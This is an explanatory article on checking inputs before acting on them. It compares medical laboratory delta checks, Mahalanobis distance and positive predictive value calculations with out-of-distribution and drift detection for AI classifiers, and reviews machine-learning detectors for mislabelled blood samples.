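# Detecting anomalous inputs before an AI system acts, using laboratory quality control methods

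## How laboratories and AI systems decide whether an input can be trusted

An input check is a test that a laboratory or a piece of software runs on incoming data to decide whether to act on it. If an input fails, the system holds the result or request until someone has reviewed it. Medical laboratories have relied on such checks for decades. In 1965, Hoffmann and Waid proposed monitoring the average of patients' results for signs of trouble, according to *Practical application of the patient data-based quality control method*. Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) begins its history of unfamiliar inputs to deep neural networks in 2016.

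A difficulty in both fields is that the person or software acting on the data usually cannot see what the data describe. A doctor reads a potassium value on a screen and never handles the tube of blood. A driverless car's braking software receives the label "pedestrian" and little else.

### From the patient's arm to the doctor's screen

*Right Patient, Wrong Sample* (Astion, 2006) discusses a 54-year-old man in hospital for knee surgery. On the morning of the operation, the phlebotomist who drew his blood put another patient's labels on the tubes. Hospital policy required a nurse or doctor to verify the man's identity and initial the label. Because the shift was changing, the phlebotomist took the tubes to the nurses' station, where a nurse who had not seen the patient initialed the labels.

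When tubes reach a laboratory, staff compare two identifiers on each tube with the same two on the request form, and cancel the test if they differ. Here they agreed, probably because the form carried the same wrong details. Most samples then go through a centrifuge, and an instrument measures how much light the serum absorbs. This reveals haemolysis (burst red cells, which leak potassium into the sample) as well as excess bile pigment or fat, and the laboratory can then hold a spoiled sample. But this check would not have caught the error here, because the blood attributed to the man was unspoiled blood from someone else.

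To check the measurement itself, laboratories test the instrument at intervals with control samples, whose composition is known. Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues (2020), in *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, insist that no result should leave the laboratory while a control is out of range. But a control can't show whose blood is in the next tube. The last chance to hold a result comes just before release, when a technician or a program compares it with the range typical of healthy people and with the patient's own earlier values. The second comparison, called a delta check, caught the swap. A technician noticed that the other patient's haemoglobin had changed far too much since the day before, and traced the error to the whole set of tubes, including the one for matching transfusion blood. Staff drew a new sample before surgery, and the man was not harmed.

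Like most laboratory errors, the one in his case occurred before analysis. Mrazek and colleagues attribute 62% to 68% of laboratory errors to the steps before analysis, 13% to 15% to the analysis itself, and the rest to the steps afterwards. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory*, an analysis of voluntary incident reports, attributes 77.1% to the steps before analysis. Most errors therefore arise outside the analysis, which is the part of the process that laboratories control most tightly.

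Astion also reports that laboratories catch about 85% of mislabelled specimens before a result goes out. The true rate is probably lower, because nobody can count swaps that were never discovered. In *Key incidents identified by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia*, Jayanetti, Roxby and Badrick (2025) gathered 1.5 million incidents from 55.3 million testing episodes in 2024, and they warn that laboratories are likely to under-report samples from the wrong patient for the same reason.

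### An AI system that acts on what it receives

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a driverless car, cameras record the road, a trained model identifies objects in the images, a planner chooses a course, and controllers steer. The camera corresponds roughly to the phlebotomist in laboratory testing, and the planner to the doctor. Someone has to decide where in this sequence the system may stop and hold an input.

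An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which developers trained or validated the model. Hodge and colleagues add that whether an input is OOD depends on what it is compared with. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain that engineers designed a European car for. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but it may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. Both are OOD for the model, but only the Chinese sign violates the design assumptions. Li and colleagues instead distinguish inputs from familiar categories that look different, such as a cartoon of a cat, from inputs in entirely new categories.

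Models often give a confident answer to such an input because of how classifiers work. In a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, the last step is the softmax, which converts the raw scores for the classes into positive numbers that add up to one. People read these numbers as probabilities, but there is no output for "neither". Training also gave the model no reason to learn any features except those that separate cats from dogs. If a picture of an aeroplane contains a feature that goes with cats, the output can be "cat" at 99%.

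Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a simple linear formula within each. Now take an input x and multiply it by an ever larger number α. Eventually αx enters a region that it never leaves, and from there on the score of each class k is

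f_k(αx) = α(V_k · x) + a_k

where V_k and a_k are fixed numbers for that region. Unless two classes have identical slopes, the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to α for almost every x. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a softmax output of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Confidence approaches certainty as the input moves away from anything in the training data.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values cannot. For ordinary photographs, the evidence is experimental. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, by rejecting images that the classifiers labeled with low confidence. When the confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The model's own confidence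 is therefore a poor check on its inputs, and a separate check is worth having.

### One bad input, or all of them from now on

A mislabelled tube is a single-input fault, an error that affects only one input. A miscalibrated instrument causes a lasting shift, which affects every input from the time it begins. The two kinds of error need different checks.

The usual measure of how odd a single value looks is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between the value and the average:

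z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the value, μ the average and σ the standard deviation, which measures the normal spread. Suppose a laboratory flags any result with a z-score beyond 2 in either direction. If results follow a bell curve, it flags about 4.6% of them when nothing is wrong. If the instrument drifts so that every result is half a standard deviation too high, the share rises to about 7.3%, which nobody checking results one by one would notice. The drift is clear in the average of 100 results, because chance alone typically moves that average by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, a fifth as much as the drift does. Now suppose a swapped tube produces a single result four standard deviations out. That result is obvious on its own, but it moves the average of 100 results by only 0.04 of a standard deviation, which is too little for a monitor of averages to detect.

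Machine learning has the same division of labour. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) separates OOD detection, which flags individual samples, from drift detection, which looks for lasting change in batches. It treats data validation (checks for missing values, wrong formats and broken data pipelines) as a third activity. In its worked example, visits by younger users suddenly drop in the web logs that feed a model for predicting which customers will leave. The drop has three possible causes, and the statistical alert is the same for each. A marketing campaign for older shoppers might explain it, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale might have changed how young people behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Someone might also have changed the data format and corrupted the logs.

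A laboratory or AI system can also choose whether to check that an input is plausible in itself or that it doesn't differ too much from the previous one. The haemoglobin value in Astion's case was plausible in itself, because it came from a real man fit enough for elective surgery. It was suspicious only in comparison with the other patient's result from the previous day. The second check is impossible for a patient's first blood test, or for a photograph that a classifier will process once, because there is nothing earlier to compare them with.

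The choice also arises for lasting shifts. A laboratory can use a control sample to check the instrument against a known value, or use a running average to compare this week's patients with last week's. Hodge and colleagues give the example of software that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system that assumes Fahrenheit, so that a warm day of 30 degrees is treated as just below freezing. Each reading is possible, and if the fault was there from the first day, it causes no change to detect. Only a comparison with a known temperature would expose it.

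### Several measurements at once

Checking each value separately ignores the relationships between measurements, many of which change together. Haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) normally rise and fall together. Contamination with potassium-EDTA, an additive in some blood tubes, can raise potassium and lower calcium, and the two changes together may be stronger evidence of contamination than either alone.

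The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a whole set of values lies from the average, taking account of how the variables normally move together. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, give its square as

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is now the list of one patient's results, μ the list of averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how much each test varies and how closely each pair of tests varies together. For two tests with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, this becomes

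D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

When two tests have a correlation of 0.9, a patient with z-scores of +1.8 and −1.8 passes a limit of ±2 on each test, but the pair's squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) is 64.8, which puts it about 8 units from the average. A patient with +1.8 on both tests has a D² of 3.4 and lies about 1.85 units away, which is unremarkable. The distances differ so much because, at this correlation, the difference between the two z-scores has a standard deviation of only 0.45. The first patient's difference is 3.6, eight times that standard deviation.

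Using the distance as a check requires a limit. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan use 5.991 for the squared distance with two tests, which 5% of healthy people exceed if results follow a two-dimensional bell curve. *Normocalcemic Hyperparathyroidism*, a study of calcium and parathyroid hormone, uses 7.378, which 2.5% exceed. A joint limit also keeps false alarms from accumulating across tests. Two separate 95% ranges for unrelated tests pass only 90.25% of healthy people (0.95 × 0.95), and twenty such ranges pass 36%. In Kutsal Mergen and Karahan's simulations, separate ranges flagged about 9.5% of people when the correlation was 0.3 and 7.8% when it was 0.8, while the Mahalanobis limit flagged 5% throughout.

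However, the distance measures how rare a result is, and a rare result can be correct. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan use it to find people who may be ill. An input check would use it to find samples that may be faulty, but a very sick patient's sample can have as large a distance as a contaminated one. Analysts can also apply the measure to the internal features of a neural network, where Li and colleagues found other problems with it.

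### What a flag is worth

Four quantities describe how well a check performs. The detection rate, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of faulty inputs that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound inputs that it flags, or one minus the specificity. The base rate is how common the fault is among all inputs. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged inputs that are in fact faulty, and it's the one that matters most to the person who has to review the flags. It follows from the other three by Bayes' theorem, with a full derivation in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*:

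PPV = (detection rate × base rate) / [detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is faulty, and a check detects 95% of faults with a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are faulty and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound ones. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 95 out of 5,090, or about 1.9%, so a reviewer examines about 54 flags for each real fault.

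Improving the detection rate barely raises the PPV. Even a 100% detection rate lifts it only to just under 2%, whereas halving the false alarm rate lifts it to 3.7%. For half of all flags to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000, which is roughly the base rate.

People usually get this wrong. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of answers were wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence. Hefter and colleagues cite a coronavirus test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Its PPV is 2.0% when 5 in 10,000 people are infected and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000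 are.

The base rate is often the least certain of the four numbers. Astion puts published mislabelling rates at about 0.05% of specimens, but says pathologists who investigate their own hospitals typically find 0.2% to 0.3%. Raising the base rate from 0.05% to 0.3% alone increases the PPV of the check above from 0.9% to 5.4%.

The lowest tolerable PPV depends on how disruptive a hold is and how often inputs arrive. A laboratory can repeat a test or ask for a new tube, and fifty unnecessary repeats may be acceptable if they prevent one transfusion of the wrong blood. A driverless car that checks ten camera frames a second with a 5% false alarm rate would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

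## Comparing a result with the patient's previous one

A delta check exposed the swapped tubes before the knee operation. According to Yenice (2017), in *Use of Delta Checks*, Nosanchuk and Gottmann proposed the method in 1974 to find misidentified samples and made the comparisons by hand. Ladenson described a computerised version a year later. The check relies on a person's blood usually changing less from one day to the next than it differs from another person's. This holds much better for some tests than for others, and better for healthy people than for hospital patients, who supply most of the repeat samples.

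### From two results to a hold

To set up a delta check, a laboratory has to decide how to express a change, how old the previous result may be, and how large a change to tolerate. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, list four ways to express the change. If x₁ is the previous result, x₂ the current one and t the number of days between them, they are:

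absolute difference = x₂ − x₁

percentage change = 100 × (x₂ − x₁) / x₁

rate of change = (x₂ − x₁) / t

percentage rate of change = 100 × (x₂ − x₁) / (x₁ × t)

Suppose a patient's creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove, rises from 80 to 100 micromoles per litre in two days. The absolute difference is 20, the percentage change 25%, the rate 10 per day and the percentage rate 12.5% per day. Hong and colleagues' hospital holds an inpatient's creatinine result if it has risen by more than 50% or fallen by more than about 36%. For sodium it uses the absolute difference, and holds a result that has risen by more than 7 milliequivalents per litre or fallen by more than 8.

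The time window varies between laboratories. Straseski, in *What limits should I use for my delta checks?*, gives the example of a sodium rule that applies only to results within three days of each other. Most laboratories in a survey that Ford (2015) describes look back five to seven days at most. Even in hospitals, many results have no earlier one inside the window. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, examined a year of inpatient data from Barcelona and found a previous result for only 46% to 63% of results, depending on the test.

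When a change exceeds the limit, the software holds the result and a technician investigates. In a flow chart that Yenice reproduces from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, which writes guidelines for laboratories, the technician first checks whether the previous result was invalid, the tube is contaminated, or the patient has just had surgery or a transfusion. The technician can then test the instrument by repeating the measurement on another one. If the blood came from someone else, the laboratory cancels the order, calls the ward and warns any other laboratory that received tubes from the same draw.

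Yenice also describes a case in which the check flagged several chemistry and haematology results from one patient, but staff didn't hold them. Staff phoned the ward, where a nurse acknowledged the call, then confirmed the chemistry results and released everything. The laboratory then matched blood for a transfusion, with no earlier blood group on file for comparison. The patient received two units and had a transfusion reaction, because someone had drawn the sample from the wrong person. Repeating a measurement can't reveal this kind of error, since the wrong person's blood will give the same result twice.

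### How much change is normal

One way to choose the limit is to ask how large a change chance alone would produce in a stable patient. An instrument gives slightly different values for the same blood, and the patient's true level also fluctuates around a set point. Laboratories express both as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. Let CV_A be the analytical variation and CV_I the variation within a person. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so a single result has a standard deviation of √(CV_A² + CV_I²). The difference between two results has twice the variance of one result, which multiplies the standard deviation by √2. If the differences follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. This gives the limit that laboratories call the reference change value (RCV):

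RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

*Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses an analytical CV of 2.5% and a within-person CV of 4.7% for creatinine. The combined CV is √(2.5² + 4.7²) = 5.32%, and multiplying by √2 and by 1.96 gives a limit of 14.8%. If a stable patient's creatinine was 80, the next result should therefore be between about 68 and 92 95% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.58 raises the coverage to 99% and the limit to 19%.

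In practice, patients' results exceed these limits far more often than the formula predicts. Yilmaz and colleagues applied the 19% limit, which about 1% of stable patients should exceed, to a week of results. They ran control samples every two hours that week to confirm that the instruments were sound. Even without the dialysis clinic, 937 of 5,484 results (17%) exceeded the limit, and the rate among inpatients was 21%. In Hong and colleagues' study of 491,699 pairs of inpatient results, the 95% limit flagged 15.9% of creatinine results and 45.7% of glucose results, whereas the hospital's existing rules flagged 2.1% and 2.5%.

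The formula fails because its within-person CV describes people in a steady state. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro point out that limits derived from it leave out the changes that disease and treatment cause. They instead used hospital records to set limits that would flag the largest 5% of rises and the largest 5% of falls. For creatinine, the limits were −25% and +40%. This method fixes the workload in advance, since about 10% of each test's results are flagged. They say they chose 10% arbitrarily, taking into account how many staff were available to review flags. Neither method accounts for how many swapped tubes will go undetected.

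### Why some tests reveal a swap

When someone swaps two tubes, the second result belongs to another person, so the difference also includes the gap between two people's set points. The typical size of that gap depends on the variation between people, CV_G. The index of individuality (II) compares the variation within a person to the variation between people:

II = √(CV_A² + CV_I²) / CV_G

A low index means that each person's results stay within a narrow part of the population's range. According to Yenice, a test is useful for finding misidentified samples if its index is below 0.60, and the index for creatinine is 0.37.

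Tan, Markus and Loh (2020), in *Relationship between biological variation and delta check rules performance*, worked out that a delta check's false alarm rate depends on the size of its limit relative to the variation within a person, and its detection rate depends on the limit's size relative to the variation between people. Their predicted detection rates agreed well with historical patient data, but false alarms were more common than predicted. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because some patients vary more than others.

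The rule catches more swaps when the index is lower. For a rough estimate, suppose that all variation follows a bell curve and that the limit is the 95% reference change value, so that 5% of sound results fail. Differences between results from two people are then √(1 + 1/II²) times as spread out as differences between two results from one person. For creatinine that factor is 2.9, and the rule catches about half of all swaps. With an index of 0.60, it catches 31%.

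The detection rate is much lower for sodium, because the body regulates it so tightly that levels hardly differ between people. *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* reports a between-person CV of 1.0% for sodium, the lowest in the European database of such figures. Hong and colleagues give 0.60% for the variation within a person and 1.05% for their instruments. These figures give an index of about 1.2, and the same calculation gives a detection rate of 13%, not far above the 5% of sound results that the rule also flags.

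Mean red cell volume (MCV), the average size of a person's red blood cells, is about as steady as sodium within one person. In Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro's data, 90% of changes in either test were within 4%. But MCV varies more between people. Its range in healthy adults is about 80 to 100 femtolitres, while the normal range for sodium is only 135 to 145 mmol/L, so another person's MCV is much more likely to differ noticeably from the patient's previous result. MCV also stays steady through events that change other blood counts. After a haemorrhage, Yenice explains, the bone marrow takes two to three days to begin releasing new cells, and until then the average size barely changes.

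Simulations support this choice of test. Straseski reports that Strathmann, Baird and Hoffman (2011) modelled mislabelled samples using historical results and found that MCV had the highest positive predictive value and the fewest false alarms. They judged that the usual limits for sodium and potassium were unlikely to detect mislabelling. They also found that rules did not transfer well between hospitals. For example, a haematocrit rule performed badly in a hospital with many cancer and transplant patients.

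### Testing the check on known errors

Researchers measure detection rates by swapping results in old data. In *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, Ovens and Naugler (2012) used more than 8,000 pairs of results for each of five tests from hospital patients in Calgary. The results in each pair were no more than 96 hours apart. They exchanged the second results of randomly chosen patients until 1% of the pairs were wrong, ran six published rules for each test, and repeated the process ten times. The table shows some of these rules and the PPV each would have if 1 sample in 1,000 were swapped.

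| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | PPV at 1 swap in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, percentage change | 26.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Creatinine, absolute difference | 77.7% | 30.8% | 0.25% |
| Creatinine, rate of change | 82.8% | 50.0% | 0.17% |
| Chloride, percentage change | 10.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Sodium, absolute difference | 20.4% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Potassium, percentage change | 18.6% | 6.4% | 0.3% |

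The creatinine rule with the highest detection rate also flags half of all correct results. At similar false alarm rates, the creatinine rule detects 26% of swaps and the sodium rule 20%, a much smaller gap than theory predicts for stable patients. Sick people's creatinine changes a lot in four days, so a limit that avoids most false alarms also misses most swaps.

Ovens and Naugler published much higher PPVs: 58.2% if 1 sample in 100 is swapped and 12.1% if 1 in 1,000 is. But they combined the 82.8% detection rate for creatinine with a 0.6% false alarm rate from a sodium rule that caught only 2.8% of swaps. When each rule's own two rates are used, none of the rules they tested has a PPV above 1.2% at 1 swap in 1,000. These lower PPVs support their conclusion, that the check may not be worth the effort of investigating its flags, more strongly than their published figures do.

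Comparison with previous results works no better for children. Tan, Markus and colleagues (2020), in *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children*, shuffled children's results for 57 tests and searched for the most accurate limit for each. Even at those limits, accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, where 0.50 is the accuracy of guessing when swapped and sound pairs are equally common. Accuracy was also only weakly related to the index of individuality, so a laboratory can't safely choose tests for children from the index alone. One possible reason is that children's normal values change as they grow; newborns, for instance, have unusually large red cells.

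Checking several tests at once can help, since a swapped tube should disturb many of them, but every added rule adds false alarms. In *An approach to optimize delta checks in test panels*, Tan, Markus and Loh (2020) tried holding children's results only when more than a certain number of tests in a panel failed. This kept the false alarm rate below 10%, but the detection rate was only 25% to 45%, and some single tests did better. More ambitious programs learn from past results how to weigh many tests together.

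Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tested their limits on real errors instead of simulated ones, using 43 erroneous reports from their laboratory's records. Of these, 31 came from samples contaminated with intravenous fluid and 12 from mislabelled samples. Potassium was the best single test, catching 27 of the 42 reports that included it. Creatinine caught 10 of the 12 mislabelled samples. Sodium caught 5 of the 12 and MCV only 4, the reverse of what we would expect from the simulations, although twelve samples are too few to rank the tests. Together, the limits for potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin caught all 43 errors.

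That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because staff had found the 43 errors through the laboratory's ordinary review of implausible results, which had little chance of catching a swap between two patients with similar blood. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro also did not measure false alarms. Their limits for each test flag 10% of results by design. If changes in the five tests were unrelated, 41% of sound samples would fail at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). The true figure is probably lower, because related tests tend to change together, but it would still be far too high for a busy laboratory to investigate every flag.

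### What 49 laboratories found

The best evidence from daily practice comes from Q-Probes, a benchmarking programme of the College of American Pathologists. Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, asked 49 laboratories to record what they did about their delta check alerts and what they found. Each laboratory contributed up to 100 testing episodes, each consisting of one collection of samples and the tests run on them. The 4,505 episodes included 6,541 alerts.

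Of these episodes, 234 (5.2%) had a problem with the testing. Interference, such as from burst red cells, accounted for 77, contamination for 62 and clotting for 51. Another 27 were miscellaneous, and 5 were errors in the analysis itself. Only 12 were mislabelled samples, about 1 in 375 episodes, although the check was invented to find them. Talbert told Ford that he too had thought of delta checks as a way to find misidentified samples.

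Most alerts reflected real changes in patients. The laboratories attributed 1,472 episodes to physiological causes, 1,318 to treatment and 846 to transfusions. They reported the results without change or comment in 2,512 of 4,500 episodes (56%) and withheld them in 136 (3%).

The 12 mislabelled samples are a minimum, because laboratories did not investigate every alert. Staff took some action on 86% of haemoglobin and potassium alerts but only 47% of glucose alerts. According to Ford, a tenth of the laboratories left almost 80% or more of their alerts uninvestigated. A delta check compares two samples, either of which may be faulty, but laboratories checked the current sample 36 times as often as the previous one. The previous sample was at fault in 23.8% of testing problems.

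The number of alerts depended heavily on how each laboratory had set its limits. The median laboratory had 3 alerts per 1,000 tests, with a range from 0.3 at the 10th percentile to 8 at the 90th. Hong and colleagues counted 39 alerts per 1,000 tests for inpatients under their hospital's existing rules and concluded that those rules needed revision.

### How barcodes devalued an old rule

When Nosanchuk and Gottmann proposed the delta check, staff matched tubes to patients by hand. Many hospitals now print a barcode on each patient's wristband, and a nurse scans the wristband and the tube before drawing blood. A Taiwanese hospital introduced such a system in its emergency department in August 2007. *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2016) reports 64 identification errors among 424,738 samples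 in the year before and 14 among 419,905 in the year after.

If the laboratory had applied Ovens and Naugler's percentage rule for creatinine to all of these samples, and every error had been a swap, the rule would have caught about 17 swaps and raised about 9,300 false alarms in the first year. In the second year, it would have caught about 4 swaps and raised about 9,200 false alarms. The PPV would have dropped from 0.18% to 0.04% because swaps had become about 4.5 times rarer, even though the rule, its detection rate and its false alarm rate had stayed the same.

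Across the whole hospital, identification errors fell more over a longer period, from 0.0511% of samples in 2005 to 0.0015% in 2014. By then the hospital had also stopped letting staff relabel most tubes and had automated labelling for outpatients. These figures include unlabelled tubes and tubes that did not match their request forms. Laboratories catch most mislabelled samples on arrival, as Astion notes, so even fewer are left for a delta check to detect.

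A rule that was useful in 1975 can therefore become a burden even if nobody changes it. Karger (2017), in *To Delta Check or Not to Delta Check That Is the Question*, found that technicians in her own laboratory habitually ignored certain flags because there were too many to assess. Errors go undetected when their flags are ignored, so the actual detection rate falls too. Karger adds that no regulation requires laboratories to review their old limits, and that there is no agreed standard for an effective delta check. Each laboratory director has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real error detected.

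### Finding contamination and illness

Supporters of delta checks argue that the checks now serve mainly to catch problems other than swapped samples. Kampfrath (2017), in *Delta Checks Checkup*, writes that most genuine flags now come from samples that are too small, in the wrong kind of tube or contaminated with intravenous fluid. Such contamination may be invisible, and the remedy is to draw a new sample. The Q-Probes counts fit this argument, with five contaminated samples for every mislabelled one. A PPV of 5% for any testing problem is also much easier to justify than one of 0.3% for mislabelling.

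A flag can also alert a doctor to a real change, such as a sudden rise in creatinine, which may be a sign of acute kidney injury. Hong and colleagues think delta checks are now more useful for this than for finding swaps. But these flags are false alarms for someone deciding whether to trust the sample, and Yenice points out that the doctor will often already know about the change. Yenice also argues that a false alarm does the patient no harm, but lists delayed results and inappropriate treatment among the consequences in the same slides.

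Kampfrath addresses the false alarms by setting different limits for different wards, using the laboratory's own records. Dialysis patients have large swings in creatinine and potassium, and when his laboratory applied mismatched limits, the number of flags for kidney patients doubled.

Which tests a laboratory should check depends on the fault it wants to find. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* advises delta checks only for frequently ordered tests with a low index of individuality. That is sensible for finding swaps, but it would exclude some of the best tests for other problems. In the Q-Probes data that Ford reports, investigation found a testing problem behind 11.9% of sodium alerts and 14% of potassium alerts, but only 2.5% of creatinine alerts. Sodium is a poor test for swaps because everyone's level is nearly the same, but for that reason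 a large change is more likely to mean that the sample is contaminated.

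## Machine learning detectors for mislabelled blood tubes

A swapped tube replaces every result in a panel with someone else's, but a delta check covers only one test at a time. Several research groups have therefore trained programs to analyse the changes in many tests together. Most of these programs use the complete blood count, a common panel that covers red cells, white cells and platelets and includes MCV. In the most informative trial, Farrell, Makuni and colleagues ran a program on routine samples in Sydney for 22 weeks and investigated the ones it ranked as most suspicious (*A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of Wrong Blood*, 2023). Most of the other evidence comes from simulated errors.

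### Training on simulated swaps

A classifier learns from labelled examples, which hospital records can't supply because nobody knows which past tubes held the wrong blood. Researchers therefore make their own by pairing each patient's latest results with the previous ones, then replacing the latest results in about half the pairs with another patient's. They compute the change in every test and train a classifier to tell the swapped pairs from the unchanged ones. *A machine learning approach to protect patients from blood tube mix ups* (Graham, 2024) gives an invented example in which a patient's white cell count has changed by 1.6 since the last sample, and the swap raises that change to 9.7.

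Farrell estimates that laboratory staff come across at most a handful of real mix-ups in a year, whereas a program can train on tens of thousands of examples produced this way.

The largest recent study of this kind, *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025), started with records of 799,721 samples from a German hospital. It excluded samples taken within 90 days after a transfusion, patients with only one sample, and samples missing any of nine blood count measures, which left 523,844. It paired each sample with the patient's previous one if they were taken no more than 30 days apart. It made swaps only between patients whose samples came from the same ward within the same 24 hours, because nurses are more likely to confuse two patients on the same ward than two picked at random.

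Sürmeli and colleagues used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of limits to the nine differences, so the forest is in effect a large collection of delta checks on several tests at once. They trained a separate forest on every possible combination of the nine measures. MCV was the best single measure, and the best measure to add to it was the red cell distribution width (RDW), which describes how much a person's red cells vary in size. Adding measures beyond the sixth made little difference, and three of the nine are calculated from the others anyway.

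They scored each combination by its F1, which combines the detection rate and the PPV:

F1 = 2 × PPV × detection rate / (PPV + detection rate)

In Sürmeli and colleagues' tables, the best three measures (haemoglobin, MCV and RDW) have an F1 of 89.8% in cross-validation and 89.6% on samples from a later period, very slightly below the 90% they write that three measures are enough to exceed. The bigger problem is that half of the pairs in these tests were swaps, which makes a high PPV easy to get. When they assumed that 0.5% of samples were wrong and set the threshold to catch 80% of swaps, the PPV was about 9% with three measures and 17% with all nine. With the threshold set to catch 50% of swaps, the PPV with all nine rose to 34%.

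Even 0.5% may be too high an estimate of the share of samples that are mislabelled. A PPV of 17% under those assumptions implies a false alarm rate of about 1.9%. If the share is only 0.03%, which is Farrell's figure, the same forest at the same threshold would have a PPV of 1.2%.

### Testing on real errors and in other laboratories

Tortosa-Carreres, Vañó-Bellver and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, used real errors as well as simulated ones. Their model uses 16 blood count and chemistry measures from hospital patients. They developed it on 432 cases, half of them errors, and tested it on two external groups of 800 and 460 cases. In each external group, 5% of cases were errors, half of them real and half simulated. The model detected at least 90% of errors, with a false alarm rate of 1% to 2%.

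With a detection rate of 90%, those false alarm rates give a PPV of 70% to 83% when 5% of samples are wrong, but only 4% to 8% when 1 in 1,000 is wrong. Tortosa-Carreres and colleagues rightly describe their external groups as more realistic than the balanced one, but errors were still more than a hundred times as common in them as in Farrell's estimate. The real errors, like those that Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro used, are also ones that somebody had already discovered.

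The model also did better than single-test delta checks and a method based on the Mahalanobis distance, though the team made this comparison only on the original 432 cases. It probably did better than the Mahalanobis method partly because that method measures only how unusual a change is among correctly labelled pairs, while a classifier also learns what swaps look like. A classifier can give less weight to a big rise in white cells, which infection often causes, and more to a small change in MCV, which illness rarely produces in a day.

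Most of the improvement over single-test limits in *A highly accurate delta check method using deep learning* came from combining tests, and less came from machine learning. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 22 blood count measures at one Beijing hospital and tested it at another, which used a different manufacturer's instrument. The network classified 93.1% of pairs of results correctly. A statistical formula that added up the changes across tests classified 90.9% correctly, while limits on single tests reached only 56% to 81%, even after tuning.

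A model that works in one laboratory may do worse in another. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a multicentre study by Seok and colleagues of tumour markers, substances in the blood that doctors use to follow cancers. Seok and colleagues trained and internally validated their models on 397,751 results, and tested them on another 215,339 from three outside laboratories. The models beat conventional delta checks, but their performance varied between markers and between laboratories.

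### Five samples a week in Sydney

Farrell and colleagues trained their model on 135,128 current and previous blood counts from the laboratory where they planned to use it. They chose gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike the models in earlier studies, theirs could handle samples with missing results.

The main obstacle was the rarity of mislabelled tubes. The best model from the earlier simulations had a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. If 0.03% of tubes are mislabelled, 10,000 samples contain 3 errors. The model would catch nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 100 correctly labelled samples, so only about 3% of flagged samples would be mislabelled (the positive predictive value).

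Farrell and colleagues raised the threshold until the program flagged only as many results as staff could investigate. At the end of each week, the program ranked that week's results by their predicted probability of being a swap, and staff investigated the top five. They tested the current and previous samples for blood group and other inherited markers on the red cells. A mismatch indicates that the blood came from two different people.

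Over the 22 weeks, the program ranked 38,187 results, all of which had already passed the laboratory's routine checks. Staff investigated 110 samples and found 12 errors, a PPV of 10.9%. According to Farrell, this was six times the rate at which standard procedures found such errors.

The weekly quota made a PPV much higher than 10.9% almost impossible. The laboratory processed about 1,700 of these results a week. If 0.03% were wrong, an average week contained about half an error. Even a perfect ranking would then have filled most of the quota's five places with correctly labelled samples, for an expected PPV of about 10%.

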